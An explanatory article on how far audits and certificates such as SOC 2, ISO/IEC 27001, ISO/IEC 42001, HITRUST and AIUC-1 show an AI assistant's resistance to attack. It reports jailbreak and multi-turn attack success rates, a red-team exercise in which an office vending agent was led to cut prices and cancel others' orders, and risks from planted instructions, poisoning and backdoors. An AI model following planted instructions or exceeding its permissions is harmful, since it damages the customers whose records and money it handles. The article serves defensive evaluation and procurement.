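The number of turns also affected the success rate. With reasoning off, single-prompt attacks on the same Grok model succeeded 34.2% of the time. A vendor could accurately have reported the model's attack success rate as 34.2%, 43.5% or 88.3%, depending on the test conditions. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7% with one prompt to 24.7% over several turns, and for Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. For Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, it fell from 34.1% to 7.9%, the lowest multi-turn rate of all, so a customer who chose a model by its single-prompt rate would have ruled out the one that did best in longer conversations.

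These models are no longer the newest, and many of the successful attacks produced material such as hate speech or profanity, so the success rates don't transfer to attacks that hide instructions in an email. Cisco also uses the findings to develop its own AI security product. The difference between Grok's two settings is still useful evidence, because Cisco had no obvious reason to favour one of them.

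In Anthropic's browser test with safeguards on, Opus 4.8 did slightly better with extended reasoning off. The difference is small, since the 0.5% rate with reasoning on represents only about six successful attacks if all 1,290 attempts counted. But the result doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes a model safer. The customer needs results for the setting its own product uses.

Cisco has asked model providers to document how a model's security changes with its reasoning mode, filter level and temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are). According to SiliconANGLE, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires tests of adversarial robustness but does not specify how many turns they must cover or which kinds of attack they must include.

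### From the model's card to the finished product

The company behind the email assistant might answer the customer's question about prompt injection with a link to the model provider's system card. Even an excellent card may describe a system that differs from the assistant in several ways that affect security.

The assistant may lack the safeguards in the provider's own products, as happened with Opus 4.8. It may also run with different settings. For example, an application provider might switch off reasoning for routine email to save time and money, and the customer might never notice. VentureBeat advises customers to get written confirmation of which published rate applies to their integration, though often none will.

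A test result reported under a model's name may not apply to the product a customer uses. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A jailbreak test of Fable's safeguards would therefore provide little evidence about a product built on Mythos. With Fable 5, some requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, so a customer whose work often touched on cybersecurity could have paid for Fable 5 and received many answers from Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive prompt injection in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

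The assistant's permissions matter most because they determine what a successful attack can do. OpenAI tested Vendy, an AI agent that managed a vending machine in one of its offices. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red got Vendy to cut its prices, offer something worth over $100 for only 50 cents, and cancel someone else's order. Vendy could do these things because its builders had given it control over prices and orders. They could have limited the loss without changing the model, by adding ordinary code that refused any price below cost and let customers cancel only their own orders.

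## What do SOC 2 and ISO 27001 establish about an AI vendor?

A SOC 2 report is good evidence that a vendor ran the security controls the report describes, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is good evidence that a vendor manages information security systematically. Neither shows how a model responds to hostile text. But both documents are worth reading closely, because the controls often include limits that still hold after an attack on the model succeeds, such as which records an assistant's account can open.

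### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2, and an independent accountant carries out the examination. The vendor writes much of the report, starting with management's assertion that its description of the system is accurate and that its controls were adequate. The description covers the services, infrastructure, software, staff, procedures and data, and must disclose significant incidents that resulted from failed controls. A customer buying the email assistant can check the description for the mailbox connection and the name of the model provider. If the description covers only an older product from the same vendor, the rest of the report applies only to that product too.

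A SOC 2 examination covers up to five trust services categories. *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), by the audit firm Tevora, describes security as the foundation. Vendors can add the other categories to suit their services and customers.

| Category | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Security | Whether outsiders or unauthorised staff can get into the system |
| Availability | Whether the assistant runs as reliably as the vendor promised |
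| Processing integrity | Whether an update reaches the right customer record, complete and accurate |
| Confidentiality | Whether the vendor protects contracts in the mailbox and deletes them on time |
| Privacy | How the vendor collects, uses and disposes of personal information |

Processing integrity comes closest to covering whether the assistant does its work correctly, but many vendors leave it out. The report from QuesTek (2026), which sells materials design software, covers only security.

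Each category has criteria that state what the vendor's controls must achieve. Security has 33. One requires the vendor to match people's access to their roles but lets the vendor decide how. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) also list "points of focus" to consider when judging whether the controls meet each criterion. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains that a vendor does not need a control for every point of focus, as long as its controls materially meet the criterion. Two vendors with equally clean reports can therefore have controls of quite different strength.

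The vendor also sets part of the standard it is audited against. QuesTek's controls had to provide "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements. If a vendor promises to encrypt email but promises nothing about planted instructions, the auditor has much more to check on encryption than on planted instructions.

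A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively, as Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains. Type 1 applies to a single date and Type 2 to a period, usually three to twelve months. QuesTek's Type 2 report, for example, covers March 2025 to February 2026.

The end date matters because AI products change quickly. An unsigned guide on stateofai.pages.dev (2026) says that OpenAI's SOC 2 report, as it stood in April 2026, covered the API platform and the business and education versions of ChatGPT from January to June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, after the audited period had ended. The login and access controls may well have stayed the same, but the report is not evidence that they did. Vendors often fill such a gap with a bridge letter, an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed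 since the audit.

### Tests, exceptions and the opinion

The most informative part of a Type 2 report is usually the list of controls, tests and results. For the email assistant, three entries might look like this:

| Vendor's control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A second engineer approves every software change | Inspected the records of 25 of the year's 400 changes | One change had no approval |
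| The vendor closes a leaver's account within a day | Compared the list of leavers with the active accounts | No exceptions |
| An outside firm runs a penetration test every year | Read the firm's report and checked that the vendor fixed serious findings | No exceptions |

The unapproved change is an exception, a case where the control did not work as described. Its importance depends on what the engineer changed. A new button colour hardly matters, but a change to the assistant's standing instructions could affect every customer.

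A sample with no failures doesn't show that every change was approved. If the auditor had picked 25 of the year's 400 changes at random and found all of them approved, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with more than 40 changes (about 11%) having skipped approval.

The penetration test gets a clean result even if the testers never sent the assistant a hostile email, because the vendor promised only an annual test. The accounting firm EY expects auditors to become less tolerant of such general wording. Its *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* gives "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" as an example of a description that may no longer suffice. EY does this kind of audit, so more detailed procedures would also mean more work for firms like it.

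The auditor's opinion appears at the front of a SOC 2 report. An unqualified opinion means the vendor's description of its system was fair and its controls were suitably designed and, in a Type 2 report, effective, in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the same, with a named exception. An adverse opinion means the problems were too serious or widespread for a qualified opinion, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form one. Exceptions in the tests do not always lead to a qualified opinion, since another control may have covered the failure. A customer who reads only the opinion could therefore miss an exception such as an unapproved change. The opinion is also weak evidence if the auditor did not actually do the tests, a doubt that arises when several vendors' reports share the same template.

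### Subcontractors and the customer's own duties

The company behind the email assistant probably rents its servers from a cloud provider and sends each email to another company's model. A vendor's audit report can cover these subcontractors in two ways, according to a US Department of Labor comparison of audit types (2022). With the inclusive method, the description and the auditor's tests cover the subcontractor's relevant controls. With the carve-out method, the report names the subcontracted service and the controls the vendor relies on, but the auditor does not test those controls.

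Carve-outs are common because large providers have no reason to open their premises to every small customer's auditor. If the assistant's vendor has carved out the model provider, the vendor's report contains no tests of how that provider stores email text or who can read it. The customer then needs the model provider's own SOC 2 report, and should check that it covers the service the assistant uses. The AICPA also has a separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme. According to the Department of Labor's comparison, that examination holds management responsible for every control, including those that third parties perform.

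A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to run. The email assistant's vendor might assume that each customer removes former employees, chooses which mailboxes to connect and limits which records the assistant can change. The auditor doesn't check whether customers do this. If a customer connects every mailbox and grants full write access, the vendor keeps its clean opinion, but that opinion depends on an assumption that is false for that customer.

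### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the responsibilities, policies and routines a company uses to manage security risks. The company first decides which products, sites and teams the system covers. It then identifies the risks, decides what to do about each, checks whether its measures work, and fixes those that don't.

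These requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, as Control Institute's *Audit Criteria* explains. In the 2022 edition, an annex lists 93 reference controls, on subjects from staff screening to secure coding. The company records in a statement of applicability which controls it needs, whether they are in place, and why it has left any out. Customers usually receive only the certificate, a page or two that names the scope, but they can also ask for the statement, which is often more useful.

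ISO 27001 does not set a maximum level of risk. A vendor could identify prompt injection as a risk to its email assistant, add a filter, estimate the remaining risk and have a senior manager accept it. If the vendor followed its own method and kept records, it could meet the standard. Accepting some risk is often reasonable, but the vendor decides how much to accept, and the risk is to the customer's data. A customer can therefore learn more by asking how the vendor assessed the risk of prompt injection than by asking whether it has a certificate.

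A certification body audits the company in two stages, looking first mainly at documents and then at whether staff follow them. The company must address any serious failure to meet a requirement before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for surveillance audits, which each cover only part of the system, and do a fuller audit before renewal. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, check the competence of certification bodies. Some bodies sell certificates without accreditation, so customers should look for the accreditation mark.

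If the vendor launches its email assistant a week after a surveillance audit, the auditors may not see it for a year, and then only if the certificate's scope covers it. The scope might read "development and hosting of customer management software", and the customer would have to ask whether that includes the assistant.

US government customers also have evidence from FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing the security of cloud services that agencies use. In August 2025 it began prioritising AI services such as chat assistants for federal staff. An authorisation covers a particular service within a stated boundary, so a vendor's government edition may be authorised when its commercial edition is not. FedRAMP draws on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which includes access control, monitoring and penetration testing. The catalogue sets no limit on how often planted instructions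 may succeed, so an authorisation is weak evidence about a model's behaviour, though it is strong evidence about the cloud service around the model.

### Five attacks and the controls that apply to them

Neither the SOC 2 criteria now in force nor the ISO/IEC 27001 annex mentions prompt injection or jailbreaks, but some of their ordinary controls make these attacks harder or limit the damage.

| Attack | Ordinary controls that help | What usually stays untested |
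|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Narrow permissions, activity logs, alerts | How often the assistant follows planted instructions |
| Jailbreak | User accounts, usage limits, suspension of abusers | How often the model complies with forbidden requests |
| Poisoned data | Restricted access to training data, approval of changes | Whether data from outside is already poisoned |
| Model theft | Access control, encryption, monitoring of large transfers | How much an attacker can learn through ordinary queries |
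| Leakage between customers | Separate storage, permission checks, testing of changes | Whether a shared model reproduces one customer's data for another |

The most valuable control against indirect prompt injection is a narrow set of permissions. Roval AI's *SOC 2 for AI agents*, an unsigned blog post, suggests that auditors will ask how a company limits each agent's access to tools and how it monitors for injection attempts. It links these questions to existing SOC 2 criteria on access and monitoring, but this is only one reading of the criteria, and auditors don't have to follow it. If an auditor does follow it and confirms that an AI assistant's account cannot delete records, the customer has assurance that a malicious email can't make the assistant use that account to delete them, however the email is worded.

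But the assistant needs permission to update records. If a planted instruction makes it replace a customer's bank details, the access controls will all have worked as designed, and the log will record an authorised account making a permitted change. Monitoring might catch the change, but an auditor normally checks that alerts exist and that staff respond to them, not what share of attacks triggers an alert.

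Login controls do little against a jailbreak, because the attacker is often a user with a valid account, but they do let the vendor identify and suspend someone who keeps trying. A SOC 2 audit can also cover a small part of model safety. A vendor could list its output filter as a control, and the auditor could confirm that the filter ran throughout the year, but would not find out what it missed. The guide on stateofai.pages.dev slightly overstates the gap when it describes model safety as entirely outside the scope of SOC 2.

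Access controls help protect against some data poisoning. A disgruntled employee or an intruder might add false examples to the training data, which is harder when access is restricted and a second person must approve changes. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends traceable records of data flows and model changes, and continuous monitoring for exposure to malicious or corrupt training data. It places these controls under processing integrity, a category that vendors often leave out of their SOC 2 reports. With good records, a vendor that discovers poisoned data can work out which models it affected.

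An attacker who plants text on a public website doesn't need access to the vendor's systems. The vendor's staff collect the text, approve the dataset and train the model according to procedure. If the text creates a backdoor, ordinary monitoring may not detect it for a long time.

Ordinary security controls are much better suited to preventing model theft, at least when the thief breaks in and copies the weights. The vendor can limit who may read the files, encrypt them and investigate unusual transfers, and an auditor can test these controls. The audit's scope still needs checking, because a company may train its models on separate research computers. According to stateofai.pages.dev, OpenAI's report covered products sold to customers. Theft matters to customers because someone with a copy of the weights can practice attacks privately, where the vendor cannot see the failed attempts or close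 an account.

Theft by query is harder to detect, because each request may look like normal use. Usage limits make it more difficult, but SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 do not require anyone to measure how much an attacker could learn from the answers.

When data leaks between customers, the cause is often an ordinary software fault. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced it to a fault in an open-source library, which a change to OpenAI's own servers had made much more frequent. Separate storage, permission checks and careful testing of changes reduce this risk. For the email assistant, an auditor could check whether a search on behalf of one company ever returns another company's mail.

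That test would not be enough if the vendor had trained a shared model on several customers' email. The weights contain no permission system that separates one company's text from another's, so the model might reproduce a passage for the wrong customer. A customer can avoid most of this risk with a contract that forbids training on its data. An auditor can then check whether the vendor's data controls enforce that restriction.

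### Why the ordinary controls still matter

Attackers often don't need AI-specific techniques. Someone with a stolen administrator password may be able to read every mailbox connected to the assistant, even if the model resists all prompt injection.

Several AI services have failed in such ordinary ways. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a database containing chat histories and secret keys from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. That August, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Weak change management has also caused problems. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions that bypassed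 its review process.

Testing the model against attacks would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits usually cover controls over databases, access tokens and system changes, but an audit would not necessarily have caught the failures either. Auditors check samples within a set scope, and a database that someone set up outside the normal process may be in neither the sample nor the scope.

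Customers also have few other ways to get this information. They can test the email assistant with hostile messages themselves, but they cannot see whether the vendor's former engineers still have working accounts. An auditor can check this by comparing the staff list with the account list. Fixed limits on an agent also depend on the vendor's internal controls, because a rule that stops the assistant from sending mail outside the company gives little protection if one engineer can remove it without review.

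How much weight the certificates deserve depends on the product. If a product only summarises newsletters inside the vendor's own system and cannot use other tools or send anything out, an attacker gains little by hijacking it, and a break-in at the vendor may be the larger risk. For an assistant that reads strangers' email and changes records, the customer needs attack tests on the finished product as well as the certificates.

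### The revision under way

SOC 2 examinations still use criteria from 2017. In 2022, the AICPA updated the points of focus but not the criteria, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) encouraged companies to consider whether their controls and reports needed to change. The new points that Baker Tilly lists include data-flow diagrams, the security effects of new system architectures, weaknesses from suppliers, and recovery from ransomware. A data-flow diagram could show a customer where a stranger's email enters the model, but none of the listed points mentions AI.

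On 28 October 2026, the AICPA asked for comments on a full update to the SOC 2 criteria, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Tevora wrote in August, when the AICPA had published no draft, that the timing and content of the next criteria were unknown. Advice from that time is now out of date.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft deals with AI through new points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data management, model monitoring, AI governance, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The draft would also merge overlapping criteria, drop unnecessary ones and add requirements where the AICPA sees a need for more attention. KPMG's preview of the changes, *The future of SOC reporting*, says that the new criteria will apply specifically to SOC 2 and to SOC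 3, a shorter report that vendors can publish.

The standard audit that many customers already request would then include prompt manipulation and data poisoning. An auditor examining the email assistant would have a clear reason to ask how the vendor handles planted instructions, and a vendor with no answer would find it harder to argue that it had assessed its risks properly.

The change may still be smaller than it sounds. If the AICPA keeps its present approach, vendors will not need a separate control for every point of focus. Umesh says the additions help in judging whether controls adequately address the risks, and mentions no minimum level of resistance to attack. A vendor might satisfy its auditor with a policy, a filter and a yearly test, even if one planted instruction in ten still worked. Much will depend on how well auditors understand the subject. KPMG lists the audit team's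 competence among the AI issues that SOC reports raise.

Comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt them earlier. A vendor that waits for the deadline and then has its controls audited over the whole of 2028 would probably deliver its first report under the new criteria in early 2029. The AICPA is also piloting a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The certification is expected to launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

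A second draft, which followed on 17 November 2026, would update the criteria for describing the system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description could matter as much to AI customers as the controls do, because it determines whether they can tell which product the auditor examined. KPMG also names it as one of the places where a vendor's use of AI may need attention. Vendors can write better descriptions without waiting for the new criteria. For example, the email assistant's vendor could state which model it uses, who provides it, which tools and permissions the assistant has, which filters are used with it, and when any of these changed during the year.

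## Do AI-specific certificates cover what the older ones miss?

AI-specific certificates cover part of what SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 miss. Most are based on how a vendor works and don't show how its product responds to an attack. The main exception is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, because the company behind it attacks the agent before issuing a certificate. However, its published requirements for those attacks don't specify what share may succeed.

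Four schemes are worth comparing. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, sells an AI Security Certification. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs STAR for AI, in which vendors show how they measure up to the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls the alliance publishes. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works in insurance.

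| | ISO/IEC 42001 | HITRUST AI | AI Controls Matrix, STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The company's system for managing AI | Security controls on a deployed AI system | Controls from training data to product interfaces | A named agent and the controls around it |
| Does anyone attack the system? | Only if the vendor chooses to | HITRUST describes tests of controls, not attacks | The vendor should, and the auditor checks that it did | Yes, AIUC does |
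| Who sets the pass mark? | The vendor decides how much risk to accept | HITRUST: every applicable control in place | The vendor writes its own acceptance criteria | AIUC, with no published maximum attack success rate |
| How often? | Yearly checks, renewal every three years | Every one or two years | Independent assessment at least yearly | Attack tests every quarter, audit every year |
| What does the customer see? | A certificate, and more on request | A standardised report, if the vendor shares it | An entry in a public registry | A certificate or badge, and a report if the vendor shares it |

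### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

A company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in much the same way as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it has to consider how its AI systems could affect people outside the company. The standard's reference controls cover areas such as training data, information for users and model suppliers.

This helps the buyer of the email assistant. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor might never ask about prompt injection, but an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has good reason to ask how the vendor assessed that risk, who decided the filter was good enough, and what happens when the model provider releases a new version. A vendor with clear answers is more likely to notice a weakness and fix it.

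But like ISO/IEC 27001, the standard sets no threshold for robustness. Suppose one vendor decides that its assistant may follow at most 0.1% of planted instructions, and pays experts to measure the rate with adaptive attacks. Another runs a fixed list of attacks once a year and accepts a rate of 10%. Both can be certified if they follow their own procedures and keep records.

The accounting firm Sensiba, which audits against ISO/IEC 42001, says the standard does a good job of governing how a company manages AI but does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba also audits against AIUC-1, so it profits when vendors decide they need both certificates, but its description of ISO/IEC 42001 is accurate.

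### Management systems against prescribed controls

HITRUST, which competes with ISO/IEC 42001 for customers, criticises the standard more harshly. It argues that the standard covers how a company manages AI but not how it protects AI, so two certified companies may differ vastly in security. Auditors usually examine samples, so they may never test some of the listed controls. Certification bodies also vary in rigour, and some are not accredited, which a customer may not notice.

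HITRUST's alternative is a list of 44 AI security controls, each linked to particular threats. The controls that apply depend on how the vendor deploys its system. The vendor must have every applicable control in place, and an assessor must test them all. HITRUST then reviews the assessor's work. The main benefit for customers is that they can compare vendors. If two similar email assistants hold the certificate, the customer knows that both vendors had to meet the same requirements, which the customer could not learn from two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

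The case for a management system is that it requires a company to keep looking for risks, including ones unrelated to security, such as unfair decisions. A list of controls reflects the threats its writers knew about, so a vendor can satisfy the whole list while ignoring a new threat. A management system can also cover every AI product a company makes, while an assessment of one system leaves the others unexamined. The audit firm Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the foundation for the whole organisation, to which a vendor can add a closer assessment of its riskiest agents. HITRUST also accepts that most organisations need both kinds of scheme.

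In practice, HITRUST's approach can be closer to that of ISO/IEC 42001 than HITRUST's comparison suggests. Under a draft HITRUST requirement on training data, a company must document at least twice a year whether it needs extra measures against evasion and poisoning, such as training on examples of attacks, and then carry out those it considers necessary. The assessor examines the policy, the procedure and the evidence that the company followed them. A company that decided in good faith that it needed no extra measures could apparently pass, much as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. The final wording may be stricter, and other HITRUST controls may leave less to the vendor's judgement.

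In a HITRUST report, as in a SOC 2 audit, "tested" may therefore mean only that an assessor confirmed a filter was in place, without finding out what it misses.

HITRUST also advertises that 99.62% of its certified environments have had no breach. The figure covers its certified environments in general, so it is weak evidence about the AI certificate. It lacks a comparison with similar companies that have no certificate, and companies that volunteer for a demanding assessment were probably more careful to begin with. If a hostile email made an assistant change a customer's bank details, that might not count as a breach, since nobody broke into the vendor's servers.

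### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

The AI Controls Matrix has separate audit guidelines for different kinds of company. This suits a product like the email assistant, where one company trains the model and another builds the application. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* directs auditors to check that the scope of a company's audits explicitly includes AI features, and to focus on how those features are integrated and how the product uses programming interfaces and handles data.

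The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) goes into more detail about attacks. It tells auditors to sample models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing before release. Auditors also check that the provider tests for evasion, model extraction, poisoning and misuse, and that its regular red teaming covers several languages and types of input. They look for signs that the findings led to better filters, and that the provider retested repaired models, with adversarial tests where relevant.

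An auditor who followed these steps would catch a provider that had never tested for prompt injection. Under SOC 2's current criteria, a provider could avoid scrutiny of this testing by making no promises to customers about prompt injection.

The auditor still checks that tests happened but does not run them. The matrix requires a company to have acceptance criteria for new versions but lets the company write them. Its auditors are supposed to use professional judgement because the technology changes fast, so one auditor might accept a fixed list of 50 attacks as regular red teaming, while another might ask for a campaign by outside experts.

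The auditor also takes some of the evidence from other certificates, collecting the model provider's SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports to check that it has independent assessments. If the email assistant's model provider shows a customer these reports alongside an assessment against the matrix, the customer may be looking at the same audit twice. But the auditor also confirms that the reports cover the training environment and data pipelines, which an ordinary certificate may leave out.

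STAR for AI has two levels that a customer could easily confuse. In the first, the vendor answers a questionnaire about its own controls and publishes the answers in a registry, while the second involves an outside assessor. A first-level entry is useful because the answers are public and follow a common format, so a customer can compare vendors and quote the answers in a contract. But it is still the vendor's own account, and a customer can't tell from "listed in the STAR registry" which level the vendor has reached.

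### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what the buyer of an email assistant wants to know. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against it, describes a process that takes most companies four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor decides which agents to submit, usually starting with those that have the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard, and help the vendor fill the gaps.
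3. AIUC attacks the agent, testing for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool use, false statements and harmful output.
4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba says the auditor must look at production code, configuration and logs, so the vendor cannot pass with policy documents alone.

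AIUC sets out the requirements in a supplement to its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The supplement also shows how the requirements work together, using the example of an agent tricked into paying an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that it logs every tool use. A tester then tries to make the agent take forbidden actions or open restricted data. The report records what the tester found, what the vendor fixed and what risk remains.

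AIUC-1 certification of the email assistant would combine two kinds of evidence that usually come separately. An auditor would have checked the limit on which records the assistant can change, and a tester would have tried to get around it. However, human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control in AIUC-1, so a certified assistant may be able to change bank details without a person's approval.

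AIUC-1 also addresses several of the other attacks that the older certificates leave mostly untested. It calls for jailbreak attempts, barriers between customers' data, and usage limits and simulated attacks to make theft by query harder. It gives poisoning much less attention. A vendor must investigate the company that supplies its model, but AIUC lists checks for a tampered model file as optional, and those checks could easily miss a backdoor planted before the model's release.

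The July requirements call for adversarial testing at least every quarter and list red teaming, prompt injection and simulated malicious tool use as examples. But they do not require attackers who know the agent's defences and revise their attacks to beat them, and they set no minimum number of attempts per goal. Most of the defences that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* had looked strong until they were tested with adaptive attacks. AIUC's testers may well use such attacks, but customers have to ask whether they do.

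### Quarterly tests and quarterly revisions

Frequent retesting is an advantage over a yearly audit because products and attacks change quickly, but a product can still change between tests. OpenAI published safety documents for new models in both October and November 2026. If the email assistant's vendor had switched to a new model the day after an AIUC test, customers could have used the updated assistant for almost three months before AIUC tested it.

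In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent whenever someone changes its model, instructions, tools, permissions or safeguards. AIUC-1 itself leaves more to the vendor, which must list the changes that need approval and run its own tests before making them. A customer could ask for a contract term requiring notice of the same changes.

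AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents. Mindgard sells attack testing and recommends its own product for the periods between AIUC's tests. Regular revision keeps the requirements closer to current threats than those of an international standard that takes years to update. However, two certificates issued in the same year may rest on different requirements, so the release date of the standard matters as well as the date of the certificate.

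In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about certifications for many years, advises customers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit. He also advises them to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what to submit. A company with five agents could certify the safest one and put the badge on its home page.

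### What 900 tests can show

In August 2026, KPMG's US firm announced that its agent aIQ Capture had become the first AI product from a Big Four accounting firm to earn an AIUC-1 certificate (KPMG, 2026). It reported that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, covering false statements, conversations in high-risk areas, unsafe content, prompt injection and other scenarios.

The announcement gives neither the results nor the number of tests of each kind. If a quarter of 900 tests were prompt injection attempts and none succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 1.3%, assuming independent attempts. With only 50 such tests, the bound would be about 6%. The certificate also wouldn't show whether any attacks had succeeded, because vendors can fix weaknesses during the process. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor, describes the testing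 stage as finished when the weaknesses have been found and mitigated.

Other descriptions of AIUC-1 give larger numbers. Sensiba refers to thousands of adversarial prompts, and Mindgard to more than 5,000 scenarios. Mindgard says the total includes many variations on the same kinds of attack, and that what matters is whether they suit the agent's tools and permissions. Five thousand attempts to make the email assistant say something offensive would show very little about whether a stranger's email can change a customer record.

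None of the attack-test requirements in the July 2026 release sets a maximum success rate for attacks. The vendor must have the tests done, record the results, assign someone to fix the problems and follow up. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly retest. The published requirements therefore don't make clear how bad a result would have to be for a vendor to lose its certificate.

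A single threshold would have drawbacks too. A 1% attack success rate might be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters but disastrous for one that makes payments. Vendors would have a strong incentive to tune their agents to the test. AIUC advises financial institutions that they must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that neither the assessor nor the vendor can decide this for them.

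That answer works only if the institution can see the results. According to Fin, certified vendors receive an audit report that includes them, along with a badge for their websites and sales material. The email assistant's buyer needs the report, which should show how many attempts the testers made at each goal and how many succeeded before and after the vendor's repairs. If a vendor offers only the badge, the customer knows only that AIUC tested some agent and was satisfied.

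### A certifier with an interest in insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents by attacking them, issues the certificates and runs a business insuring certified agents. ElevenLabs, a voice-technology company, says it was the first company with an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers its AI voice agents.

AIUC's founders argue that the insurance makes the certificate more trustworthy. If AIUC certifies a weak agent and the agent causes a loss, AIUC loses money, whereas an ordinary auditor rarely pays when a client suffers a breach. An insurer also learns from claims which failures cost the most, and can improve the tests accordingly.

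Critics see a conflict of interest. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A vendor that fails AIUC's tests can't buy a certificate or the insurance that depends on it, so AIUC could lose two sales by being strict. Zeltser also cites security researcher Zack Korman's view that the structure creates conflicts at every step.

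The strength of the founders' argument depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, relying on media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for a partner company, which pays the claims, and earns a commission that may depend partly on the size of the losses. Suppose a policy brings in $100,000 a year, of which AIUC keeps $20,000, and the insured agent then causes a $1 million loss. The partner pays the $1 million, while AIUC may lose some commission, and eventually the partnership if such losses are common. That still gives AIUC a reason to test well, but a much weaker one than having to pay the claim itself.

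An insurer's interests also differ from a customer's, because the insurer wants to avoid large claims that its policies cover. If a hostile email makes the assistant leak a sales plan to a competitor, the customer may suffer serious harm that never becomes a claim, because nobody discovers the leak or can price the damage. A vendor may also hold the certificate without buying any insurance, in which case AIUC faces no claim. A customer who values the insurance should ask whether the vendor has a policy and whether it would pay for the customer's own losses.

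AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This last warning also applies to AIUC-1, because one company tests every certified agent, and a kind of attack that its testers overlook could work against many of them.

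More firms now do the auditing. Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind were already in the programme when Sensiba joined, and Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had received full accreditation. BSI, the British standards and certification company, also audits vendors' operational controls for the programme. But AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas national accreditation bodies oversee certification against ISO/IEC 42001.

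### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The offering is separate from the draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria.

SOC 2 covers the vendor's ordinary controls, and AIUC-1 adds tests that attack the assistant. Together they could show whether the limits that protect customers hold up against a hostile email and whether the vendor keeps those limits in place all year, which neither shows well alone.

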